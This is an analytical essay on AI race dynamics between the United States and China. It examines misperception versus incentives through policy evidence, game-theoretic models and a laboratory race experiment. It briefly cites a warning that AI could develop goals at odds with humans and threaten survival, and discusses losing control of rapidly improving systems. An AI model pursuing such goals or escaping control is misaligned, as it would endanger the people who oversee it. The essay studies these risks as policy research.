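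The government's own language has also changed. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious, and it does leave the method and date open. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely useful technology more than a machine that rivals the human mind. Even so, the plan includes general AI, which the lower-ranking AI+ Initiative left out.

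The Chinese state appears to regard AI as strategic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment (about $150 billion at the late-2026 exchange rate) and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Investment on that scale makes the comparison between Zhipu and Microsoft seem less informative, although it is for the whole industry rather than for AGI specifically.

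Chinese models are also close behind American ones. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, R1, four months later. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, Chinese laboratories will probably be well placed to follow if American ones reach superintelligence. But some of this closeness depends on American models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has documented DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, whose answers they used to train their own.

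The case that Beijing is uninterested in superintelligence weakened in November 2026. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down. But it is now harder to argue that people near the top of the Party have never taken superintelligence seriously. Officials who do take it seriously have reason to want it first, but also to want an agreement.

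The other development was a plan from three government bodies for China's communications networks up to 2030. It includes clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026). Sharing capacity among many users is very different from giving the best chips to one AGI project, and the largest American clusters are far bigger than 10,000 chips. But a government that could monitor and schedule the country's compute could more easily concentrate it later, so Transformer's statement that there had been no move to centralise now needs qualifying.

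The growth of China's AI industry does not show that its 2017 plan was aimed at AGI. The plan set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and by December 2026 the ministry put the core of the industry at more than 1.2 trillion. If the two figures count the same things, China reached its target about four years early. But Obsolete had argued that the target was an ordinary industrial ambition, far below what anyone would expect from AGI.

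The evidence shows that several Chinese companies want to build AGI and are not far behind. It does not show that the Chinese government is racing to AGI, though the government's interest is clearly growing. American officials who fear a secret state project are probably overestimating it, and correcting them could matter. In Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical, lowering the chance that China builds superintelligence from 20 to 5 per cent was enough to make the United States abstain. But officials who fear that DeepSeek is a few months behind OpenAI are not mistaken, so better information would not remove their fear.

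DeepSeek would not necessarily overtake America if America slowed down. Arbel and Tokson argue that American advances speed up Chinese ones, because a release like o1 shows everyone which approach works. If so, an American slowdown would slow Chinese progress too. The argument weakens as Chinese companies learn to make such advances themselves, as Zhipu hopes to do with its self-training model.

### What Chinese officials believe about the United States

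There is much less evidence on Chinese beliefs about America, and most of it is indirect. The warning against travel suggests distrust of American intentions. Hsu's account suggests that officials did not fear being second, at least in 2024.

Jiang Yuhao, a scholar writing in a Chinese policy journal, argues that enormous American spending on AI has hardly raised productivity outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An official who agreed with him would expect smaller gains from AI and have less reason to hurry. But Jiang is not an official, and we can't tell from one article how many officials share his view.

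A Chinese official has reason to believe that the United States is racing, since the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. But the official could still misunderstand what kind of race this is. Several of President Trump's advisers define victory as a world that runs on American chips and software, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, has dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction. The companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI are competing mainly with each other, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke stress, but officials in Beijing could easily mistake their rivalry for a state programme.

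Americans may be making the same mistake about China, and talks are one way to find out whether either side is making it. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in September 2026.

### Honest error and useful exaggeration

Correcting a belief does little if the person who states it never held it. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. This is one person's judgement, reported second-hand, and Altman may have believed what he said. But if the official was right, evidence about China would not have changed OpenAI's behaviour,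 because OpenAI wanted the money.

The claim has since been used for many other purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, used a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to tell voters that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and tied it to every request, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated a foreign threat.

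None of this proves insincerity, since people can profit from something they believe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar effort to beat China to superintelligence. He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may be acting cynically, or he may be investing in what he believes will happen.

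Officials' background remarks to journalists can be more revealing than their public statements, though they don't prove sincerity either. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior officials under President Biden were unusually blunt in background conversations with its journalists, and that they weighed every move by whether it would keep China from reaching powerful AI first. The officials may still have wanted to shape the coverage. But if they meant what they said, evidence about China's actual plans might have changed what they did.

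Another clue is whether a speaker's conclusions follow from the claim or from the speaker's business. Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want the United States to stay ahead of China, but Anthropic concludes that controls on chip exports should be tighter, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, concludes that they should be looser. At least one of them must be wrong about how to stay ahead. Nvidia's position matches its commercial interest. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, because restrictions on Chinese competitors help the company, but its chief executive has also long argued that powerful AI would be dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian state.

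The missile gap also combined sincere belief with political and budgetary interests. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND believed the gap was real, and some of them thought they would not live long enough to collect a pension. But belief in the gap also helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960 and gave the Air Force a justification for budgets it wanted anyway.

A legislator may believe a lobbyist's claim about China even when the lobbyist does not. Better evidence could make the argument less persuasive, and a company that can no longer use it might lose a fight over regulation. But the company would still want less regulation and would look for another argument. Information can therefore help only with the legislator's misperception, not with the lobbyist's structural incentive.

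### How a false claim can make itself true

Arbel and Tokson, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warn that the idea of a race could create one. In an assurance game, for example, caution might be the better choice only for a state that thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be cautious.

Suppose China puts that chance at 0.8 and is cautious. The United States mistakenly puts it at 0.5, so it races. China sees this and races too. The Americans are now right about China, and both states are worse off than if they had stayed cautious. Telling Washington that China had been cautious would no longer help, because China is now racing.

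The effect could work through domestic politics, because talk of a race weakens the people in each country who might otherwise have stopped one. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, shortly after the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The same thing happens in Washington, where critics attacked Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation.

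It could also work through economic pressure. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's response as a snowball effect, in which each new restriction makes a cornered China look harder for its own leverage.

Believing in a race can do harm even if the rival never responds. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes between many people moving fast and moving fast being each person's best choice. Someone who confuses the two will assume that rivals can't be talked out of racing, and so won't try to persuade them. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already treated the rhetoric of a race as a risk separate from the race itself.

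The United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not trying to build one. The Manhattan Project did not provoke Germany into starting, but it showed that a bomb was possible, and Soviet spies stole the details, so it helped start a race with the Soviet Union. Gwern raises a similar possibility for AGI. If the United States built it a year ahead of a China that had not been trying, China would then have every reason to start, and it is unclear what the United States would do with its year's lead.

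The prophecy about China has so far been slow to become self-fulfilling. American companies and officials have talked of an AI race since 2017, and the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but as of December 2026 China has not announced a state project to build AGI. The new language in the Five-Year Plan and the platform for scheduling compute could be early responses to American pressure. They could also be steps any government would take as the technology improved, since China set out to lead the world in AI before most Americans had begun to worry about it.

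## Why well-informed developers may still race

A developer can gain by hurrying even when it knows exactly what its rivals can do and what they plan. In most models of such a race, a catastrophe harms every developer, including the careful ones, so no developer can protect itself by being careful alone.

### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

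Firms in the model can expect to gain from AGI until their number passes a critical level, after which they expect to lose but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A simpler model with the same ingredients shows how this works. It is an illustration, not the paper's own algebra. Suppose a firm's chance of reaching AGI in a given year is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the chance that its AGI causes a disaster equals the share of its resources that it spends on speed. A disaster costs every firm as much as the prize is worth to the winner, and losing to a safe AGI costs nothing. Firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year. If n identical firms each choose their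 best reply to the others, the chance of disaster, d, solves

(3n − 1)d² + (4k − n + 1)d − k = 0,

where k is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a firm would reach AGI if it spent everything on speed. In the table, a firm with few resources would need ten years on average at full speed (k = 1), and a firm with ten times as much would need one year (k = 0.1).

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster, few resources per firm | Chance of disaster, ten times as much per firm |
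|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% |

The chance of disaster is 14 per cent with one rich firm and 29 per cent with ten poor firms that have the same total resources.

The critical number of firms is three. Each firm then has a one-third share of a 75 per cent chance of success, which is worth 0.25. A 25 per cent chance of a disaster worth −1 cancels this out. With ten rich firms, the arrival of AGI is worth about −0.24 to each. Each firm still stays in the race, because dropping out would give up its one-in-ten chance of the prize and leave it facing roughly the same chance of disaster, for a payoff of about −0.31.

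### Why extra resources can help or hurt

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that extra resources can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, but more dangerous when it is above.

In the simpler model, the reason is whether firms want AGI sooner or later. With one or two firms, AGI is good on average for each of them, and they spend on speed partly because they are impatient. Richer firms will get AGI soon anyway, so they have less reason to be impatient and can put a larger share of their resources into safety. With five or ten firms, AGI is bad on average for each of them, and they hold back partly to postpone it. When all the firms are richer, AGI will come soon whatever any one of them does, so slowing down delays it less and they have less reason to hold back. With exactly three firms, neither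 the date of AGI nor the extra resources make a difference to them.

A cap on resources could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with two firms and less dangerous in one with ten. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress.

It is hard to tell whether the real industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number, because nobody has measured the ratio of the prize to the loss from a disaster. In the simpler model, the critical number is 2 plus that ratio, so five firms race at an expected loss if the prize is worth less than three times the loss, and at an expected gain if it is worth more.

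### How one firm's promise can slow another

A firm that can commit itself to going slower gives its competitors two reasons to slow down. They are less likely to be beaten soon, and if they are beaten, the winner's AGI is less likely to cause a disaster. Because losing is less frightening, they have less reason to take risks to avoid it.

The two rich firms in the table each put 21 per cent of their resources into speed. If one binds itself to 17 per cent, the other's best reply falls to 20 per cent, and both are better off. The promise has to be binding, because the firm that made it would otherwise do best to return to 21 per cent. A firm can also promise too much. If it binds itself to 10 per cent, its competitor drops to 18 per cent, but the firm itself ends up worse off than if it had promised nothing.

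If both firms could make a binding agreement, they would choose about 9 per cent. This may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions to develop AI faster. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that such calls need not be purely public-spirited, since rules that bind everyone relieve a firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms. Adding a competitor normally makes the race more dangerous, but private firms would have less reason to fear this one winning.

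### Are two rivals worse than ten?

Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and those with more powerful technologies are more likely to win it.

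A single developer would be safest. Two rivals are usually the worst case, because with more rivals a small increase in one developer's power is less likely to change the winner. Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its power. Two rivals will loosen their restrictions at least until another 1 per cent of power would cut the chance of survival by 0.024 per cent. Ten rivals can stop sooner, when the same increase would cut the chance of survival by only 0.009 per cent.

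This result depends on the prize being small. By Polborn's formula, two and three rivals face the same pressure when the value of the prize equals the loss from a catastrophe, and three face more pressure when the prize is larger. His model also leaves out timing and limited budgets, which produce the later result. The two models therefore do not show whether merging AI companies would make them more careful, except that a single company is the most careful in both.

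How much an advantage in power affects who wins matters as much as the number of competitors. If the effect is large enough, every developer abandons all restrictions, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

### The fear of being second

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concentrates on the moment of deployment. Two states are developing AGI, and the longer they wait, the more safety research they can do. After t years, the chance that AGI is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. Deploying costs I, a safe AGI is worth V, and the follower receives a share S of that value. If AGI is unsafe, each state loses D, whichever of them deployed it. Their expected payoffs are

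leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It drops out when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

To be worth doing in its own right, however, deployment has to meet a stricter condition, which does include the disaster:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

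Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. A state in that range expects to lose by deploying, but to lose even more if its rival deploys first.

Suppose V is 30, I is 10, D is 100, S is zero and λ is 0.5 a year. From about ten months on, each state would rather deploy than be beaten, even though the chance of disaster at that point is 67 per cent. Deployment becomes worthwhile in its own right only after 3.7 years, when the chance of disaster has fallen to 15 per cent. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait 4.9 years.

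If the disaster were ten times as damaging, deployment would become worthwhile only after 7.9 years, but after ten months the two states would still start to fear being second. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. They could do that by requiring the state that deploys to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if its system had not been certified as safe. Because only the leader would risk this money, the cost would not cancel out. Full deterrence would require a deposit of twice D, which Tan admits nobody could pay when D represents global ruin.

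### What the fear assumes

Tan compares deploying first with being beaten, but both states could also wait. After three years in the example, deploying first is worth −9 and being beaten −22. If neither deploys, both get 0 for now and their systems keep getting safer, so a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too.

The suicide region is therefore an assurance game. Tan arrives at a race because he assumes the rival will hurry, on the grounds that the race is already under way. Two states that each knew the other was patient would not have to race, no matter how well they understood the danger.

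He accepts part of this. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader would have time to be careful. But he expects this to change once a rival gets close, when the state that is behind might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

The model also allows for a false belief about safety. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it sees deploying first as a way to protect the world. Tan therefore adds a "saviour premium" of D(π_self − π_rival) to the value of leading, where D is the damage from a disaster and π is each side's chance of success. With D at 100, a state that puts its own chance at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 gains a premium of 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would rather lead even if AGI were worth nothing. Under this belief, a larger D makes the state hurry more. Tan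 sees this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, though at most one of them can be right that his company is the safest.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, gives a simple condition for restraint. Let W be the value of winning with a safe superintelligence, D the size of the loss from a disaster and q the probability of disaster. If nobody builds, nothing changes. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

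q > W / (W + D).

Mutual restraint is stable if q, the probability of disaster, is above this threshold. If a disaster is as bad as victory is good, q has to exceed 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, q has to exceed only 10 per cent, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because that does not affect the choice of a state whose rival is not building. It does affect how much a state suffers if it trusts its rival to hold back and the rival builds.

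One reader of the post objected that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of a disaster. For a leader who expects to die of old age, superintelligence could mean living almost indefinitely. Such a leader could have accurate beliefs about both the rival and the danger and still want to build it.

The model by Roussel and colleagues, in which two states either race to superintelligence or pause, allows a more detailed calculation. The winner's advantage, W, here runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where losing safely is worth nothing. The cost of losing control, C, is measured in units of a safe win. Uncertainty, σ, makes the winner harder to predict, and a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. When the two states are equally advanced, a mutual pause is stable if

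C ≥ (W / 0.3)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1.

A state pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.3)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to the three settings that Roussel and colleagues chart.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost at which a mutual pause is stable | Cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
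| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, two states that think losing control would be three times as bad as winning is good can keep a pause if they trust each other, but not otherwise. If one state is ahead by 0.2 in the same setting, the state that is behind is harder to persuade, and joins a pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

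Roussel and his co-authors describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always gets it. σ actually measures how much luck decides the winner, so it is the inverse of decisiveness. The possibility that superintelligence can't be built would be a further reason for restraint, but the model leaves it out.

A more serious problem is that the model treats a mutual pause as a perfectly safe race that one state still wins, with even odds if the two are equal. Under a real moratorium, neither state would get the prize, at least for a while. If a state valued that outcome no more than a safe defeat, the cost needed for a stable pause in the top row would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. Most states would probably prefer the status quo to defeat, so the true figure should be below 5.7, but the published thresholds may still make a moratorium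 look easier to sustain than it is.

Tan thinks a greater danger does not deter a race, while Roussel and colleagues think it can, but their formulas conflict less than their conclusions do. In Tan's model, when a state expects its rival to deploy, the danger does not affect its choice because the two systems are equally unsafe. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, a state that pauses and still wins has a safe system, so the danger matters even when the rival is racing. In both models, a greater danger favours restraint when the rival is also holding back.

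Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see the danger as large. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, as well as opinion polls and a declaration that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain that November. These show growing concern, but mostly among researchers and the public. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government promised to win the race, which suggests that a government can hear such warnings without concluding that a pause is in its interest.

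### What being first is worth

All these models require a value for being first. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume that firms value it enormously. Tan sets the follower's share near zero because he expects a superintelligent system to dominate every field, from research to war. He bases this expectation on theoretical work, chiefly Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), since no such system exists to observe.

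Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would bring such dominance. On an imagined scale of capability, an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it does not follow that an actor at level 16 could. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and progress in robotics may be too slow for AI to manufacture them quickly. If so, an actor would need a long lead to dominate, and long leads are hard to keep when each further advance takes more resources than copying the last one.

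A lead is also vulnerable to espionage and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, while stopping the most determined state spies would take level 5. A state that feared domination might sabotage its rival's data centres or even fire missiles at them. States that firmly believe AGI will bring dominance may therefore make that dominance harder for anyone to achieve.

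The main objection is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, could make a lead of months unbridgeable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who do not claim to have settled the matter, reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no state would dominate anyone. But a winner could still keep control, and a state might gamble on being that winner.

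Their argument is about domination by states, and it applies less well to companies. An AI company can profit from being first without dominating the world, because it may win customers and investors even if its competitors catch up within a year. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci analyse a race between companies for this kind of market leadership. A company that stopped believing in a decisive victory would still want to launch early.

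### How far the incentive rests on belief

Changing the prize changes the outcome in each of these models, even when every developer knows everything about its rivals. In the simpler model of the industry, with five rich firms, the chance of disaster is 28 per cent when the prize equals the loss from a disaster, 20 per cent when it is half that loss, and 6 per cent when it is a tenth. In Tan's model, a follower that kept a quarter of the value would begin to fear being second after 2.2 years instead of ten months. If it kept a third, being first would never be worth the cost of deployment in that example. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when uncertainty is 0.1 and the winner's advantage is below about 0.39, a mutual pause between equal states is stable whatever the loss from a disaster.

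A follower might keep a third of the value because a treaty or windfall clause guarantees it, or because it can catch up. A guarantee changes the rewards. If the follower can catch up anyway, its share was never close to zero, and a state that raced because it thought otherwise was mistaken about the rewards.

The value of AGI cannot yet be measured, unlike the number of missiles a rival has built. A developer that estimates it to be very high may be wrong, or may be making a reasonable guess that others do not share. Such a developer would still have a reason to race even if it knew the truth about its rivals. It might slow down if it saw competitors repeatedly catch up with the leader within months, though it could still believe that AGI would be different.

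One overconfident developer may be enough to start a race. In Polborn's model, all players end up with equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends only on the player that values victory most. The others follow because a catastrophe caused by the most reckless player would hit them anyway, so restricting themselves more would reduce their power without making them safer. If that player overestimates the prize, its haste comes from misperception. The others may have judged the prize correctly but still loosen their restrictions because its haste gives them a structural incentive to do so.

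## What people do in an experimental race where nothing is hidden

People who can see exactly how far a rival has got still take risks to beat them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online in a simple AI race. From the second round on, the players chose the risky option in 58 per cent of their moves.

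### The rules

Each player played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

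Players earned points worth 2p each. If both played Safe in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Playing Unsafe therefore always earned 1.4 points more than playing Safe. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 points for the player who was ahead at the end, or 50 each for a tie.

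Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a cap of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Players could see each other's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

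The table shows how many points a player would earn on average by making the same choice in every round. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

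With a cap of 10 per cent, Unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does. With the higher caps, the payoffs in the table form an assurance game. Under the 60 per cent cap, a player choosing between these two plans should play Safe only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 3 per cent under the 90 per cent cap.

Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which makes complete caution hard to sustain. Any lead at the finish wins the whole prize, so a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always plays Safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent cap, a player who makes that move takes a 10 per cent risk of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie.

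### Two failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap. But both groups played Unsafe on about 56 per cent of their moves. A winner who played Unsafe that often had a 33 per cent chance of a setback under the lower cap and a 51 per cent chance under the higher one.

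They also expected a player's general taste for risk to predict Unsafe play. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how they played. People who picked riskier gambles played Unsafe slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group after they had seen the first results. Its players chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of their moves. The difference from the other groups is narrowly statistically significant when the group averages are compared, but not in the regressions that account for players' backgrounds and previous moves. The group's make-up also differed, with about 69 per cent of its players coming from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Even in this group, more than a third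 of the moves were Safe, although the table gives no reason to play Safe under that cap.

### Copying the rival

Neither prediction held, so the paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses not planned in advance. Its main regressions estimate what predicted an Unsafe move across 2,888 choices by 338 participants.

The best predictor of a player's move was the rival's previous move. In the two fullest regressions, the coefficients for a rival's Unsafe move are 0.640 and 0.607, so it multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply (the chance of playing Unsafe divided by the chance of playing Safe) by about 1.9 or 1.8. A player who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe would have about a 65 per cent chance after the rival played Unsafe. These figures are for a player who had just played Safe and whose position was about average.

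The effect is smaller in the kind of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. In that regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger effect may therefore come from some pairs being more reckless throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as the effect of one move on the next, because each move also depends on everything that happened before it.

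The evidence that falling behind drives Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest regressions, each step a player is ahead cuts the odds of an Unsafe move by about 26 per cent, which is barely significant (p = 0.048). The other regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, and its 21 per cent reduction is not significant (p = 0.113).

Both estimates apply only when both players had just played Safe. Given how often people played Unsafe, that was true of at most about two in five moves. According to the same coefficients, players who had just played Unsafe were slightly more likely to do so again when they were ahead. This may be because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many of the people who were already inclined to play it.

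Players who chose Unsafe in the first round had 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe later, though this difference was clearly significant only in the simplest regression.

The researchers then built a model in which four strategies compete: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When simulated players strongly favour whichever strategy earns more, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play under the 90 per cent cap. It fits the real players' behaviour best when that preference is weak. Copying could therefore produce behaviour like that of the real players, but the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the data, so the fit is not an independent test.

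### What the players still had to guess

Participants could see their rival's position on the screen, so false beliefs about the rival's progress cannot explain the Unsafe play. In this respect the experiment supports the incentive explanation, since people can race even when they know how far ahead or behind they are.

But the players did not know what their rival would do next, so beliefs about intentions could still explain much of the racing. A player who has just seen an Unsafe move may expect another one, want to win back the lost half-step, or want to retaliate. The regressions account for position, at least roughly, but cannot separate the other motives. A survey after the race asked participants whether they had expected their rival to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but the paper does not report their answers.

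Players may also have misjudged what winning would bring. They had to pass a comprehension test, so they presumably knew how the setback worked, but its effect on their expected earnings was harder to work out. Raising the cap from 60 to 90 per cent cut the earnings of a player who always played Unsafe by three-quarters, yet people played no more carefully. Perhaps many of them underestimated the danger, or cared more about beating the rival than about the money. The instructions described the danger accurately, but players may not have believed or used that information.

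The experiment also does not measure how much of the haste came from competition, because the prize was 100 points in every group and every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they acknowledge that they did not vary it. They also recommend more transparency, but their players could already see all past conduct and had no way to commit to a future move. Progress was visible in every group, so the experiment cannot test the claim by Armstrong and colleagues that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous.

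Only a winner could suffer a setback, and the loser kept what it had earned, unlike in most models of an AI race, where the catastrophe is shared. Under the 90 per cent cap, a player facing an always-Unsafe rival did better to stay half a step behind and let the rival take the risk, but an AI developer could not escape a global disaster by coming second. The participants were also playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, and did not have to consider shareholders, regulators or their reputation as a company does.

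### Older races and simulation games

An earlier laboratory race casts more doubt on the idea that position determines effort. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory of patent races in which the gap between competitors determines how much each invests, and mostly did not find the predicted relationship. Leaders invested no more than close followers, and a widening gap did not leave the leader racing almost alone. Level competitors invested more towards the end, but this may have been part of a general tendency for investment to rise with progress, which Zizzo could not explain. The subjects chose how much to invest, so the results do not show how a rival's progress affects safety effort.

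Simulation games are closer to the real setting but harder to learn from. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, teams act as governments and AI companies over several years of imagined AI development. Unlike people choosing between two buttons, the teams can negotiate and respond to events. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

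The facilitators, however, were describing patterns they had noticed, and did not compare games run with accurate information to games run with false information. The exercise also gives the teams the goal of developing radically transformative AI, so a race in the game cannot show whether real governments and companies would have chosen that goal. The games are better suited to suggesting how a race might unfold than to measuring what causes one.

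### A decisive experiment

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to independently vary whether players receive true or false information about a rival and how much they gain by being first. Fernández Domingos and Han's race could do this with only a few changes.

Suppose one player secretly commits to playing Safe or Unsafe for the whole race, under the 60 per cent cap. The other player receives a report of that choice and then makes the same kind of commitment. The experimenters could make the reports unreliable without lying, by telling everyone that a computer reverses one report in five at random. A player who initially thought both choices equally likely would be 80 per cent sure that the rival had chosen Safe after a report of Safe, and 20 per cent sure after a report of Unsafe.

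In half of the races, the winner takes all 100 points. A player should then play Safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will be cautious. The player's choice should therefore depend on the report, and a false report should start a race that a true one would have prevented. In the other half, the winner gets 60 points and the loser 40. Safe then earns more points whatever the rival does (59 instead of 33 against a cautious rival, and 45 instead of 27 against a reckless one), so the report should make no difference.

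Players who still raced after a true report that their rival was cautious could not have been misled by a false one. If false reports that the rival was reckless made players race even with the 60–40 split, beliefs would be influencing them more than the payoffs justify. To help distinguish fear from a desire to win, the experimenters could also ask players how likely the rival is to play Safe and pay them for accurate answers. The relative size of the two effects would still depend on how often the reports were wrong and how large the prize was.

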